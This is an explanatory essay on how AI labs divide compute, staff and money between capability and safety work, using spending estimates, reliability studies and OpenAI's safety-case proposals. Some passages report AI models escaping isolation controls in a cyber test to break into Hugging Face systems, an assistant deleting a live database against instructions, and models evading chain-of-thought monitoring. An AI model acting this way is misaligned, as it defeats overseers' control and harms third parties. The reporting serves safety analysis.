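# How AI labs divide effort between making models more capable and making them safe and reliable

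## What AI labs spend their effort on, and what counts as safety

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Each lab has to divide its effort between making models more capable and making them safe and reliable. Writers on the subject usually describe this split as a ratio of safety to capabilities. They disagree about the ratio's size, partly because they disagree about which work counts as safety and which as capabilities.

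### Computing power, people and money

A lab has computing power ("compute"), people and money to allocate. Money can buy more of the other two, but slowly, because experienced researchers are scarce and some data centre spending is for capacity that will only start running later. So a lab that decided this month to double its safety research would mostly have to take the chips and researchers from other work.

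AI labs use their chips mainly for capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability research covers the experiments and training runs that aim to make models able to do more. Safety research studies how models cause harm and how to prevent it. Serving customers means running finished models to answer their requests. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, training and other research and development, so it includes both capability and safety research but not serving customers.

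Inference means running a trained model, and it falls on both sides of this division because labs run models both for customers and internally. Researchers run models to generate training data, to test them and, increasingly, to write code. Some of this code comes from coding agents, which are models that write and run software with little supervision. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a short analysis by Emberson for the research organisation Epoch AI, valued the agents' work for OpenAI's researchers at the prices outside customers pay and found the total doubling about once a month. In the spending figures that follow, "inference" refers to running models for customers.

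These uses compete because they run on the same kinds of chip. Processor time used to answer customers is unavailable for experiments, and safety and capability experiments compete for time in the same way. The competition matters more because labs can't rent as many chips as they want. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put this year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and still judged it too little to meet full demand. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the price of an hour on a graphics processor, the usual chip for AI, had risen by about 30% by May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put growth in the supply of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, at three- to fourfold a year and growth in demand at perhaps tenfold, though the two are hard to compare directly.

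However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a lab may be unable to switch that capacity to research. This capacity made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025, and different uses do compete for the rest.

### Where the computing power goes

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI found enough information to assemble a breakdown for Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The percentages here are shares of each company's total expenses.

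| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Z.ai (January–June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (included above) | 27% | 15% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from the documents they had to publish when they listed their shares in January 2026. Anthropic's figures are less reliable because Epoch worked them out from press reports of the company's own projections near the end of the year, inferring the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Still, research compute is the largest single item for all three companies, and at MiniMax and Z.ai, whose accounts list staff separately, it costs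 two to three times as much as staff.

For OpenAI, the evidence covers only compute. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, so research took roughly three-quarters of the total. The $5 billion depends partly on an assumption about accounting. Reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute whose cost was spread over "multiple years" of accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and brings the total to $5 billion. By 2025 the split between research and inference was about even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research's share fell even though Epoch AI cites a projection that spending on research compute would rise to about $9 billion that year.

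Anthropic seems to have devoted a larger share of its compute spending to research in 2026 than in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, less than a third of it on serving customers. The 2025 estimate implies a customer share of 40%, but that estimate was reconstructed from press reports and may classify spending differently from the securities filing. Total spending is also growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

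AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research, and models they never release. A smaller share goes to final training runs, which directly produce the released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

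Since the companies don't publish the cost of a final run, Denain and Wu mostly calculated it from the number of arithmetic operations the training took:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip. For example, 70,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour, all values within Epoch's ranges, would cost about $400 million.

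These estimates have wide error bars. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's total, and its training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's final-run share to about 12%, which is too low because the calculation still includes research spending on Hailuo. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting. The main finding, that final runs are a minority of the spending, holds despite these uncertainties.

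These breakdowns have no line for safety. They count both safety and capability experiments as research compute, and separating the two requires a definition of safety work that the accounts don't provide.

### Capability, reliability, safety and assurance

Suppose an office asks an AI agent to sort a folder of invoices. The agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it deletes a file somebody needed. The agent comes with no evidence of how often that happens.

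Capability is what a model can do at its best on a task. Reliability is how consistently it does the task correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how predictably it fails. An agent that sorts a folder of invoices correctly in nine runs out of ten is capable of the task, but its success rate might be different on another folder. Predictability matters because users can work around a fault they expect. If the agent failed only on scanned documents, for example, the office could keep those away from it.

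Safety work aims to stop a model causing harm, through misuse or through its own unintended behaviour. Two agents that each fail one run in ten are equally reliable, but if one reports that it couldn't finish and the other deletes a file, the first is safer. A model can also be reliable and unsafe, for example if it writes working malicious software every time anyone asks.

Assurance means producing evidence, by testing, monitoring and outside review, that a system is safe and reliable enough for a given use. If an office tests an agent ten times and it deletes files in one run, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true deletion rate is about 0.3% to about 45%, too wide to show whether the problem is minor or serious. A hundred deletions in a thousand runs would narrow the interval to between 8% and 12%. The extra testing would not improve the agent, but the office would know whether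 to give it access to the files. Developers sometimes organise such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose.

The same agent also shows how a demonstration differs from a dependable product. Someone giving a demonstration picks the task and can try more than once. If each run has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 99.9%. A customer who hands the agent twenty folders in a row needs all twenty to go right, which has about a 12% chance of happening. The customer also chooses the folders, including kinds the developer never tried. Much of the work of turning a demonstration into a product goes into handling rare cases, limiting what the agent may touch, and providing ways to undo its mistakes. This work may not improve what the agent can do at its best.

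### Work that is hard to place

Much of what labs do fits more than one of these definitions. Training on human feedback is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The trained model follows instructions better, which makes it easier to sell, and refuses more harmful requests. Both effects can come from the same training run, so there is no obvious way to split its cost between capability and safety.

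Security is hard to classify as safety work because it also serves a commercial purpose. Guarding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy, keeps the model away from people who would misuse it. It also protects a trade secret, which a company with no interest in safety would pay to do. Evaluations have a double use too, since a test of whether a model can break into computer networks can reveal a danger and also show capability researchers how their model is progressing. Similarly, an engineer who stops an invoice-processing agent from deleting files both improves the product and prevents harm.

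Misuse filters are plainly safety work. A common type, the safeguard classifier, is a separate model that checks a deployed model's inputs and outputs for misuse. It runs whenever customers use the product, so its compute falls under serving customers and is left out of totals that cover only research compute.

Counting all of this as safety gives a much larger figure than counting only research without commercial value, so estimates can differ widely even when the arithmetic is correct.

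### What a safety share is a share of

A safety share is safety work as a fraction of a stated total, such as research compute, all compute, staff, papers or spending. A percentage means very little unless it comes with both that total and a definition of what counts as safety work.

The share of a lab's spending that goes to safety depends on what counts as safety and which total it is divided by. If a lab with the budget Epoch estimated for Anthropic in 2025 spent a hypothetical $205 million on compute for safety research, that would be 5% of its $4.1 billion of research compute, 3% of its $6.8 billion of total compute, and about 2% of its total expenses. If it spent another $135 million running safeguard classifiers on customers' requests, and that counted as safety too, the share of total compute would rise to 5%, while the share of research compute would stay at 5%. At a company with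 OpenAI's 2024 proportions, dividing by the cost of final training runs alone would give a share about ten times as large as dividing by research compute.

For some labs, total compute is itself uncertain. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips that their parent companies also use to serve cloud customers and to recommend content and advertising. Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Even with an exact count of DeepMind's safety compute, an estimate of the share used for safety could therefore be off by a factor of two or more.

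The period a figure covers also matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that Anthropic attributed 6% of its AI research and development compute to safety work, but that figure covers only July 13–20, 2026. Monitoring overhead, another percentage common in this debate, is the extra computing power needed to watch a model's activity, as a percentage of the activity watched. It is separate from the safety share, so a lab could report a 5% overhead and a safety share of almost any size.

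Safety's share can also rise without any increase in safety work. This can happen through pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier capability development, often by limiting its compute. If the lab in the example halved the compute for capability research and kept safety research at $205 million of compute, safety's share of research compute would rise from 5% to about 9.5%.

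## The case for moving effort to safety once models are useful

Some researchers and lab executives argue that safety should get more of a lab's effort as its models become more capable. The argument has four premises:

1. Once a model can do a job, unreliability limits its use more than lack of ability does.
2. The harm a model could cause grows with its capability, with the number of copies in use and with how much those copies have authority to do.
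3. Safety knowledge takes time to build, and developers need it before the danger arrives.
4. Developers bear only part of the harm their models cause, so market incentives alone lead them to spend too little on preventing it.

Advocates conclude that labs should devote a larger share of their effort to safety as models become more capable. Some name a percentage, but no specific figure follows from the premises. The premises also support different kinds of safety work, because making a product dependable and preventing a catastrophe are partly separate jobs.

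### From a ratio to a condition on training

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases." His post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. In the preceding sentences, he called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, since OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

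Altman's ratio compares progress on safety with progress on capabilities, so it could rise even as safety's share of spending, staff or computing power fell, for example if safety research became more productive. There is no agreed unit for either kind of progress, so outsiders can't easily check whether the ratio has risen. Critics have instead looked at OpenAI's other plans. Lovely argued in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that Altman's reported effort to expand the world's chip supply was hard to reconcile with the post, because cheaper compute speeds up AI development without necessarily improving anyone's understanding of AI.

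OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that "Scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety." He thinks that AI could soon drive much of its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

Pachocki worries most about generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. He describes two common ways to train a model to behave well. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. They can also choose training data that gives the model a well-behaved character, but later training on very hard goals can teach it to distort its good-sounding reasoning to reach those goals.

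Because neither method is dependable, OpenAI has relied heavily on monitoring the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less dependable too. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at controlling what they write, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

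In the same essay, Pachocki says OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also hopes to use automated researchers to work on alignment. It isn't clear whether building them should count as safety or capability work. In his commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praises the essay but points out that OpenAI's default plan is still to move quickly towards self-improvement. He wants the company to back its words with action, including commitments.

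Three weeks later OpenAI published a more specific proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under it, developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

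*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the long use of safety cases in safety-critical industries and ties them to the decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build as well as to release. OpenAI's version of the safety case also applies before release, because the company's models had caused harm during internal testing.

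*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by Bu (卜), explains how the process would work. The documentation covers alignment training, the isolation of the model from other systems, and live monitoring. A second person looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff fail to acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. The leaders responsible for the run are also accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

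Such a condition avoids some of the measurement problems of a ratio. Nobody has to decide whether training on human feedback counts as safety work, or which total to divide by. If the evidence isn't good enough, the lab delays the run and has a reason to move people and chips to producing the missing evidence. The standard of evidence then determines the share of effort that goes to safety. But the people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants the run to continue, and a low standard would change very little. Pachocki wants governments or other authorities to mandate the standards, with outside auditors among those who could enforce them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, similarly committed OpenAI to working with the US Congress on mandatory national rules based on capability.

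In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

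### Unreliability as the limit on use

An unreliable agent is less useful because someone has to check its work. Suppose an agent saves an office worker 30 minutes on a task, but checking the result takes 20, leaving a net saving of 10 minutes. If the agent could correctly flag the one task in ten that it was likely to get wrong, the worker could check only the flagged tasks. Checking would then take an average of 2 minutes per task, and the net saving would rise to 28 minutes, even though the agent was no better at the tasks themselves.

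The best evidence for this premise is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 Princeton University paper by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

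Their measure of outcome consistency shows how reliability can differ from average success. They run each task several times, work out the success rate *p*, and average this score across all tasks:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can therefore both succeed in 90% of runs but score differently. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1. The second agent's failures are easier to plan around because they always happen on the same task.

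One objection, based on the same formula, is that capability research alone might solve the problem. An agent with a 99% chance of succeeding at each task would score 0.96 for consistency without any separate work on reliability. People are also adopting agents quickly despite their faults. Epoch AI estimated, for example, that the value of coding-agent use at OpenAI was doubling about once a month.

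However, the Princeton study found that reliability improved little over two years of rising accuracy. Princeton's *Key Findings* page reports moderate gains in highly structured environments but barely any on open-ended tasks. Coding may be a favourable case, since programmers can run automatic tests and undo changes. The study doesn't show that the gap will persist in newer models, and its two benchmarks can't represent all work. But its results make it risky for a lab to assume that better models will be dependable without further effort. Labs may also find the problem easy to neglect because, as Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, the industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability and even a good definition of it.

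This premise supports putting effort into reliability, but it gives little support to work on catastrophic risk, because a reliable model can still be unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks and the alignment of a model's values from their study. They also exclude safety from their overall reliability score, because an average can obscure rare but severe harm. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks, and none in the rest, would score 0.99 out of 1 on their safety measure.

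### Harm that grows with capability and use

The total harm from a model's mistakes depends on how many tasks it does, how often it causes harm per task, and how bad that harm is. If a new model causes harm half as often per task as the old one, but customers give it ten times as many tasks, it will cause five times as many incidents. If it also has access to more important systems, so that the average incident does twice as much damage, total harm will be ten times as high.

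The harm a model can do can depend as much on its permissions as on its abilities. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Deleting a database requires permission but no unusual skill. Longer tasks also increase the risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence helps a model solve difficult problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

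Greater capability can also make new kinds of harm possible. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and that they were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. A less capable model might have had the same tendencies but lacked the skill to get past the controls.

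Newer models may behave better, though, and they can help with defence. Pachocki says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He also considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, since people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop hostile agents. If more capable models reduce the risk from other people's AI by more than the risk they add, a lab could make the world safer by spending more on capability.

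But better behaviour doesn't guarantee less risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities in the company's safety policy. So Astra may misbehave less often than Sol and still be able to do more damage when it does. Mowshowitz also questions how much better aligned Astra is, and would prefer a precise claim, such as about 50% less misaligned behaviour on typical tasks. Pachocki says defence requires AI that is aligned as well as powerful, and must not become "an excuse for recklessness". A lab that trains models for defence therefore needs more alignment work too.

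Small errors add up across millions of tasks, so labs have more reason to spend on both reliability and safety as ordinary use grows. Growth in a model's most dangerous capabilities is a reason to work on catastrophic risk in particular, including security, monitoring and protection against misuse.

### The time it takes to learn how to make models safe

Altman made a version of this argument in a 2023 post, copied to the Alignment Forum as *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that a slower transition from the first AGI to more powerful systems would give people more time to work out how to solve the safety problem. OpenAI's statement about Astra is stricter about timing, saying that the company's standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead" of the risks.

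Chain-of-thought monitoring shows why an early start can matter. OpenAI recognised the method's potential while developing its first reasoning models. It hid the reasoning of o1-preview, the first one it released, mainly to avoid later pressure to train that reasoning to look acceptable, which could have taught models to hide bad intentions. The method is now weakening, and Pachocki still describes possible replacements, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity, as work in progress. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon without help from more powerful AI.

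Adding safeguards late is expensive and delays research, even when engineers already know how to build them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to review its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. Isolating software and extending a monitor mainly require money and engineering time, not new scientific knowledge, so a lab can do much of this work before it trains a model that requires it.

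Other safety work is harder to do in advance, because researchers can't observe the failures of a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's long-running model behaved in ways that existing tests had missed, which staff discovered only by using it. They suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. Chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only because reasoning models advanced. A lab that had spent heavily on safety before then might have put some of the money into problems that later models didn't have.

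This is a good reason to do some safety research on the newest models, but it doesn't justify scaling up before that research is done. OpenAI could learn from its long-running model because it had limited the model to internal use and could withdraw it. It couldn't do the same after an irreversible mistake. Developers can test safeguards on smaller training runs and move to larger ones once they have the evidence, as OpenAI said it was doing while its largest run was on hold.

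Lead time matters most for catastrophic risk. Developers can often fix ordinary reliability faults after release, once users complain, so the harm from finding them late is tolerable.

### Who bears the cost of an accident

Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage, of which the lab would pay $100 million. A safeguard that cost $20 million and cut the chance of the accident by five percentage points would be worth $50 million to society but only $5 million to the lab. A lab that considered only its profits wouldn't buy it. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it unless a law, a contract or their own principles give them a reason to spend more.

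OpenAI has acknowledged the incentive problem. Its 2023 post said it capped shareholders' returns partly to avoid an incentive to pursue unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". In 2026 it asked for government action to "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. Competition between labs can strengthen the incentive to underspend on safety.

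Labs do bear some of the harm from accidents, which weakens the argument. They can lose customers, staff and months of research. The Hugging Face incident damaged another company's systems, but OpenAI also suffered long delays and spent heavily on new controls. Labs also have a commercial reason to improve reliability, since a business whose agent keeps making mistakes can switch to a competitor.

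These pressures work best when the injured person is a customer and the lab can pay for the damage, but poorly when the victims have never bought anything from the lab or can't prove which model harmed them. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the lab, making it larger adds nothing to the lab's expected losses. The externality argument is therefore a weak case for spending more on reliability, which customers already reward, and a much stronger one for work on catastrophic risk and harm to outsiders.

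### Rising spending and a rising share

A lab can spend more on safety every year while safety's share of its spending falls. Suppose it spends $100 million on safety out of a total of $2 billion, or 5%. The next year it doubles safety spending to $200 million, but its total spending triples to $6 billion, so safety's share falls to 3.3%. A critic could truthfully say that safety had become a lower priority, even if the lab truthfully announced that it had doubled its investment in safety.

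The lab would have had to triple its safety spending to $300 million to keep the share at 5%, or increase it sixfold to $600 million to double the share to 10%. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic's spending on safety compute would have to quadruple every year to stay at the same share. Hiring experienced safety researchers that fast would be even harder.

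Whether the share of spending that goes to safety matters more than the absolute amount depends on the work. A theory of how models generalise would cost about the same to discover whether the lab had a million customers or a billion, so absolute spending is the better guide to how much a lab is likely to learn from such research. The share matters more for monitoring, which needs more compute as use grows. OpenAI put its monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, so at that rate, tripling the monitored activity would triple the compute needed to monitor it.

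Monitoring a fixed fraction of inference keeps monitoring's share of compute constant, but wider coverage raises it. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute used by the inference it covers, a lab that monitors a quarter of its inference needs extra compute equal to 5% of all its inference. A lab that monitors everything needs 20%. OpenAI widened its coverage when it decided that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. It had required monitoring for training and evaluations with tools, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, so a more dangerous model led directly to more safety work for the same amount of computing.

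The four premises therefore make a better case for more safety work than for permanently raising its share of the lab's spending. That share needs to rise only if the necessary safety work grows faster than total spending, or if the lab is already doing too little. Pachocki's view that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer supports a shift for the second reason. It is one person's judgement, without an estimate of the shortfall, but he has seen OpenAI's internal results, and his employer has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

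## The case that a separate shift to safety is unnecessary or premature

People can take safety seriously and still see no need to move effort towards it. Some think customers already pay labs to make models dependable. Others think safety and capability research overlap too much for a ratio between them to mean anything. Still others think labs should first build AI that can do research and then use it to work on safety.

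### Customers who pay for dependable models

Labs have to fix unreliable agents, whether or not anyone calls the work safety, because businesses can switch to a more dependable competitor. Anthropic also treats safety as a selling point. In WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, the company's co-founder said, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors'.

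But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also described safety as a commercial burden. In February 2026, Fortune quoted him saying that the company was under intense commercial pressure and that its safety work made things "even harder". Customers probably pay for only some of that work.

The commercial argument also has a technical half: as models get better at each step of a task, they should become more dependable without separate work on reliability. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps in a row, and one failed step ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step multiplied by itself 20 times:

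- 99% per step: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%
- 99.9% per step: 0.999²⁰ ≈ 98%

Raising the success rate of each step by less than one percentage point cuts the failure rate of the whole task from 18% to 2%. A lab that cared only about capability would still have produced a much more dependable agent.

If errors are related, the share of tasks an agent finishes can be higher or lower than if they are independent. Suppose the agent still averages 99% per step, but gets 99.9% of steps right on nine tasks out of ten and about 91% on the tenth, which is harder. It would then finish about 90% of all tasks, compared with 82% if its errors were independent, but only about 15% of the hard ones. A second attempt at each task would also help less, raising the overall share to 93%, compared with 97% if errors were independent.

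Errors can also build on one another. If small mistakes made each later step a little harder, so that an agent's success rate started at 99% and fell by a tenth of a percentage point per step, it would finish only about 67% of 20-step tasks. If its errors were independent and it noticed and repaired half of them, it would finish about 90%. A customer therefore can't judge how dependable an agent is from its average accuracy per step. Somebody has to run whole tasks repeatedly and count the failures.

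### Whether reliability has followed capability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months. The oldest models included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, while τ-bench simulates airline customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

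Some aspects of reliability improved much more than others:

| What they measured | How they tested it | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent outcomes | Ran each task five times | Still low, with little improvement |
| Robustness to faults | Made tools fail at random, with a 20% probability | Already high in most models |
| Robustness to changed formats | Renamed fields and changed date formats | Already high in most models |
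| Robustness to rewording | Gave the same instruction in five other ways | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Compared agents' stated confidence with their success rate | Clearly better |
| Discrimination | Checked whether agents were more confident on tasks they got right | Generally better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
| Following rules | Had another model look for violations, such as wrong refunds | Far fewer violations on τ-bench |

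Better calibration isn't enough for a user who wants to know which results to check. An agent that estimates an 80% chance of success on every task, and succeeds on 80% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help the user find the 20% that failed.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

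One objection is that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect this to remain true as researchers design harder benchmarks.

Part of the flat trend in consistency may come from how it is measured. The formula gives full marks for always failing a task, so a new model can lose points when it starts to succeed sometimes at tasks the old one always failed. Customers would be right not to rely on it for those tasks, but it might be as dependable as ever at its old work. So for any fixed job, capability probably does bring reliability in the end. But customers keep handing over harder jobs, including ones that the newest models can only just do.

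The measures that did improve are not clear evidence that greater capability alone brings reliability either. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained specifically for calibration and safety, though they can't confirm this because labs keep their training methods private. If they are right, the market did lead labs to fund some reliability work, and that work, not just greater capability, produced the improvement.

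More recently, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the success rates of coding agents used by the company's own researchers generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. These figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and an AI classifier judged the rest. Still, they suggest that agents can be very useful while needing a lot of supervision.

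The commercial argument is weaker when people can easily check an agent's work, because customers will buy an unreliable agent and the lab has less reason to improve it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their faults because people review the code before using it. The pressure to improve reliability is stronger when an agent works unattended, because its mistakes take effect immediately.

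The study used a single set of supporting software for each benchmark, and a lab's own products might do better. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, so reliability may have improved since.

### Work that makes models both safer and more capable

A ratio of safety to capability is useful only if people can tell the two apart. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined" with general AI progress, and gives chain-of-thought monitoring and training on human feedback as examples. A lab that had cut its work on reasoning models to fund more safety research might never have been able to use chain-of-thought monitoring. A lab could also raise its safety share by moving a team from one budget to another, without changing anyone's work.

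The overlap is larger for some kinds of alignment than for others. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether a model tries to achieve the goal people set it, from value alignment, whether it keeps to broad principles in unfamiliar or adversarial situations. Customers will pay for goal alignment, because an assistant that ignores instructions is not much use. They have less reason to pay for research into how a model behaves when it believes nobody is supervising it, which Pachocki considers crucial.

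Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure the overlap instead of arguing about it. Their title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They took 26 chat models available at the time and compared their capability with their scores on safety benchmarks:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale.
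2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and each model's score on it became its capability score.
3. They calculated the Spearman correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark. It compares rankings: 100% means that both put the models in the same order, and −100% means that one order is the reverse of the other.

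They counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests, correlate at about 82%. In this selection of their results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | QuALITY | 89% |
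| Recognising everyday ethical considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round safeguards) | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
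| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. This supports part of the overlap argument, because a developer could have raised its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model, and then announced progress on truthfulness.

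But on several benchmarks, more capable models did worse. The weapons result is almost true by definition, since the benchmark tests knowledge and more capable models know more. The sycophancy result is more informative, because a model that knows more could have been better at correcting its users. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater scale won't solve, and that new safety benchmarks should report their correlation with capability. They agreed that much supposed safety work was hard to distinguish from capability work, but they wanted researchers to separate the two more carefully rather than drop the distinction.

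The measured link between capability and reliability can also depend on the formula used. On a language benchmark, Ren and colleagues found that one measure of calibration had a 20% correlation with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, which combines calibration with accuracy, had a correlation of over 95%. Rabanser and colleagues include a Brier score in their overall reliability score, so rising accuracy may account for part of the small improvement they found.

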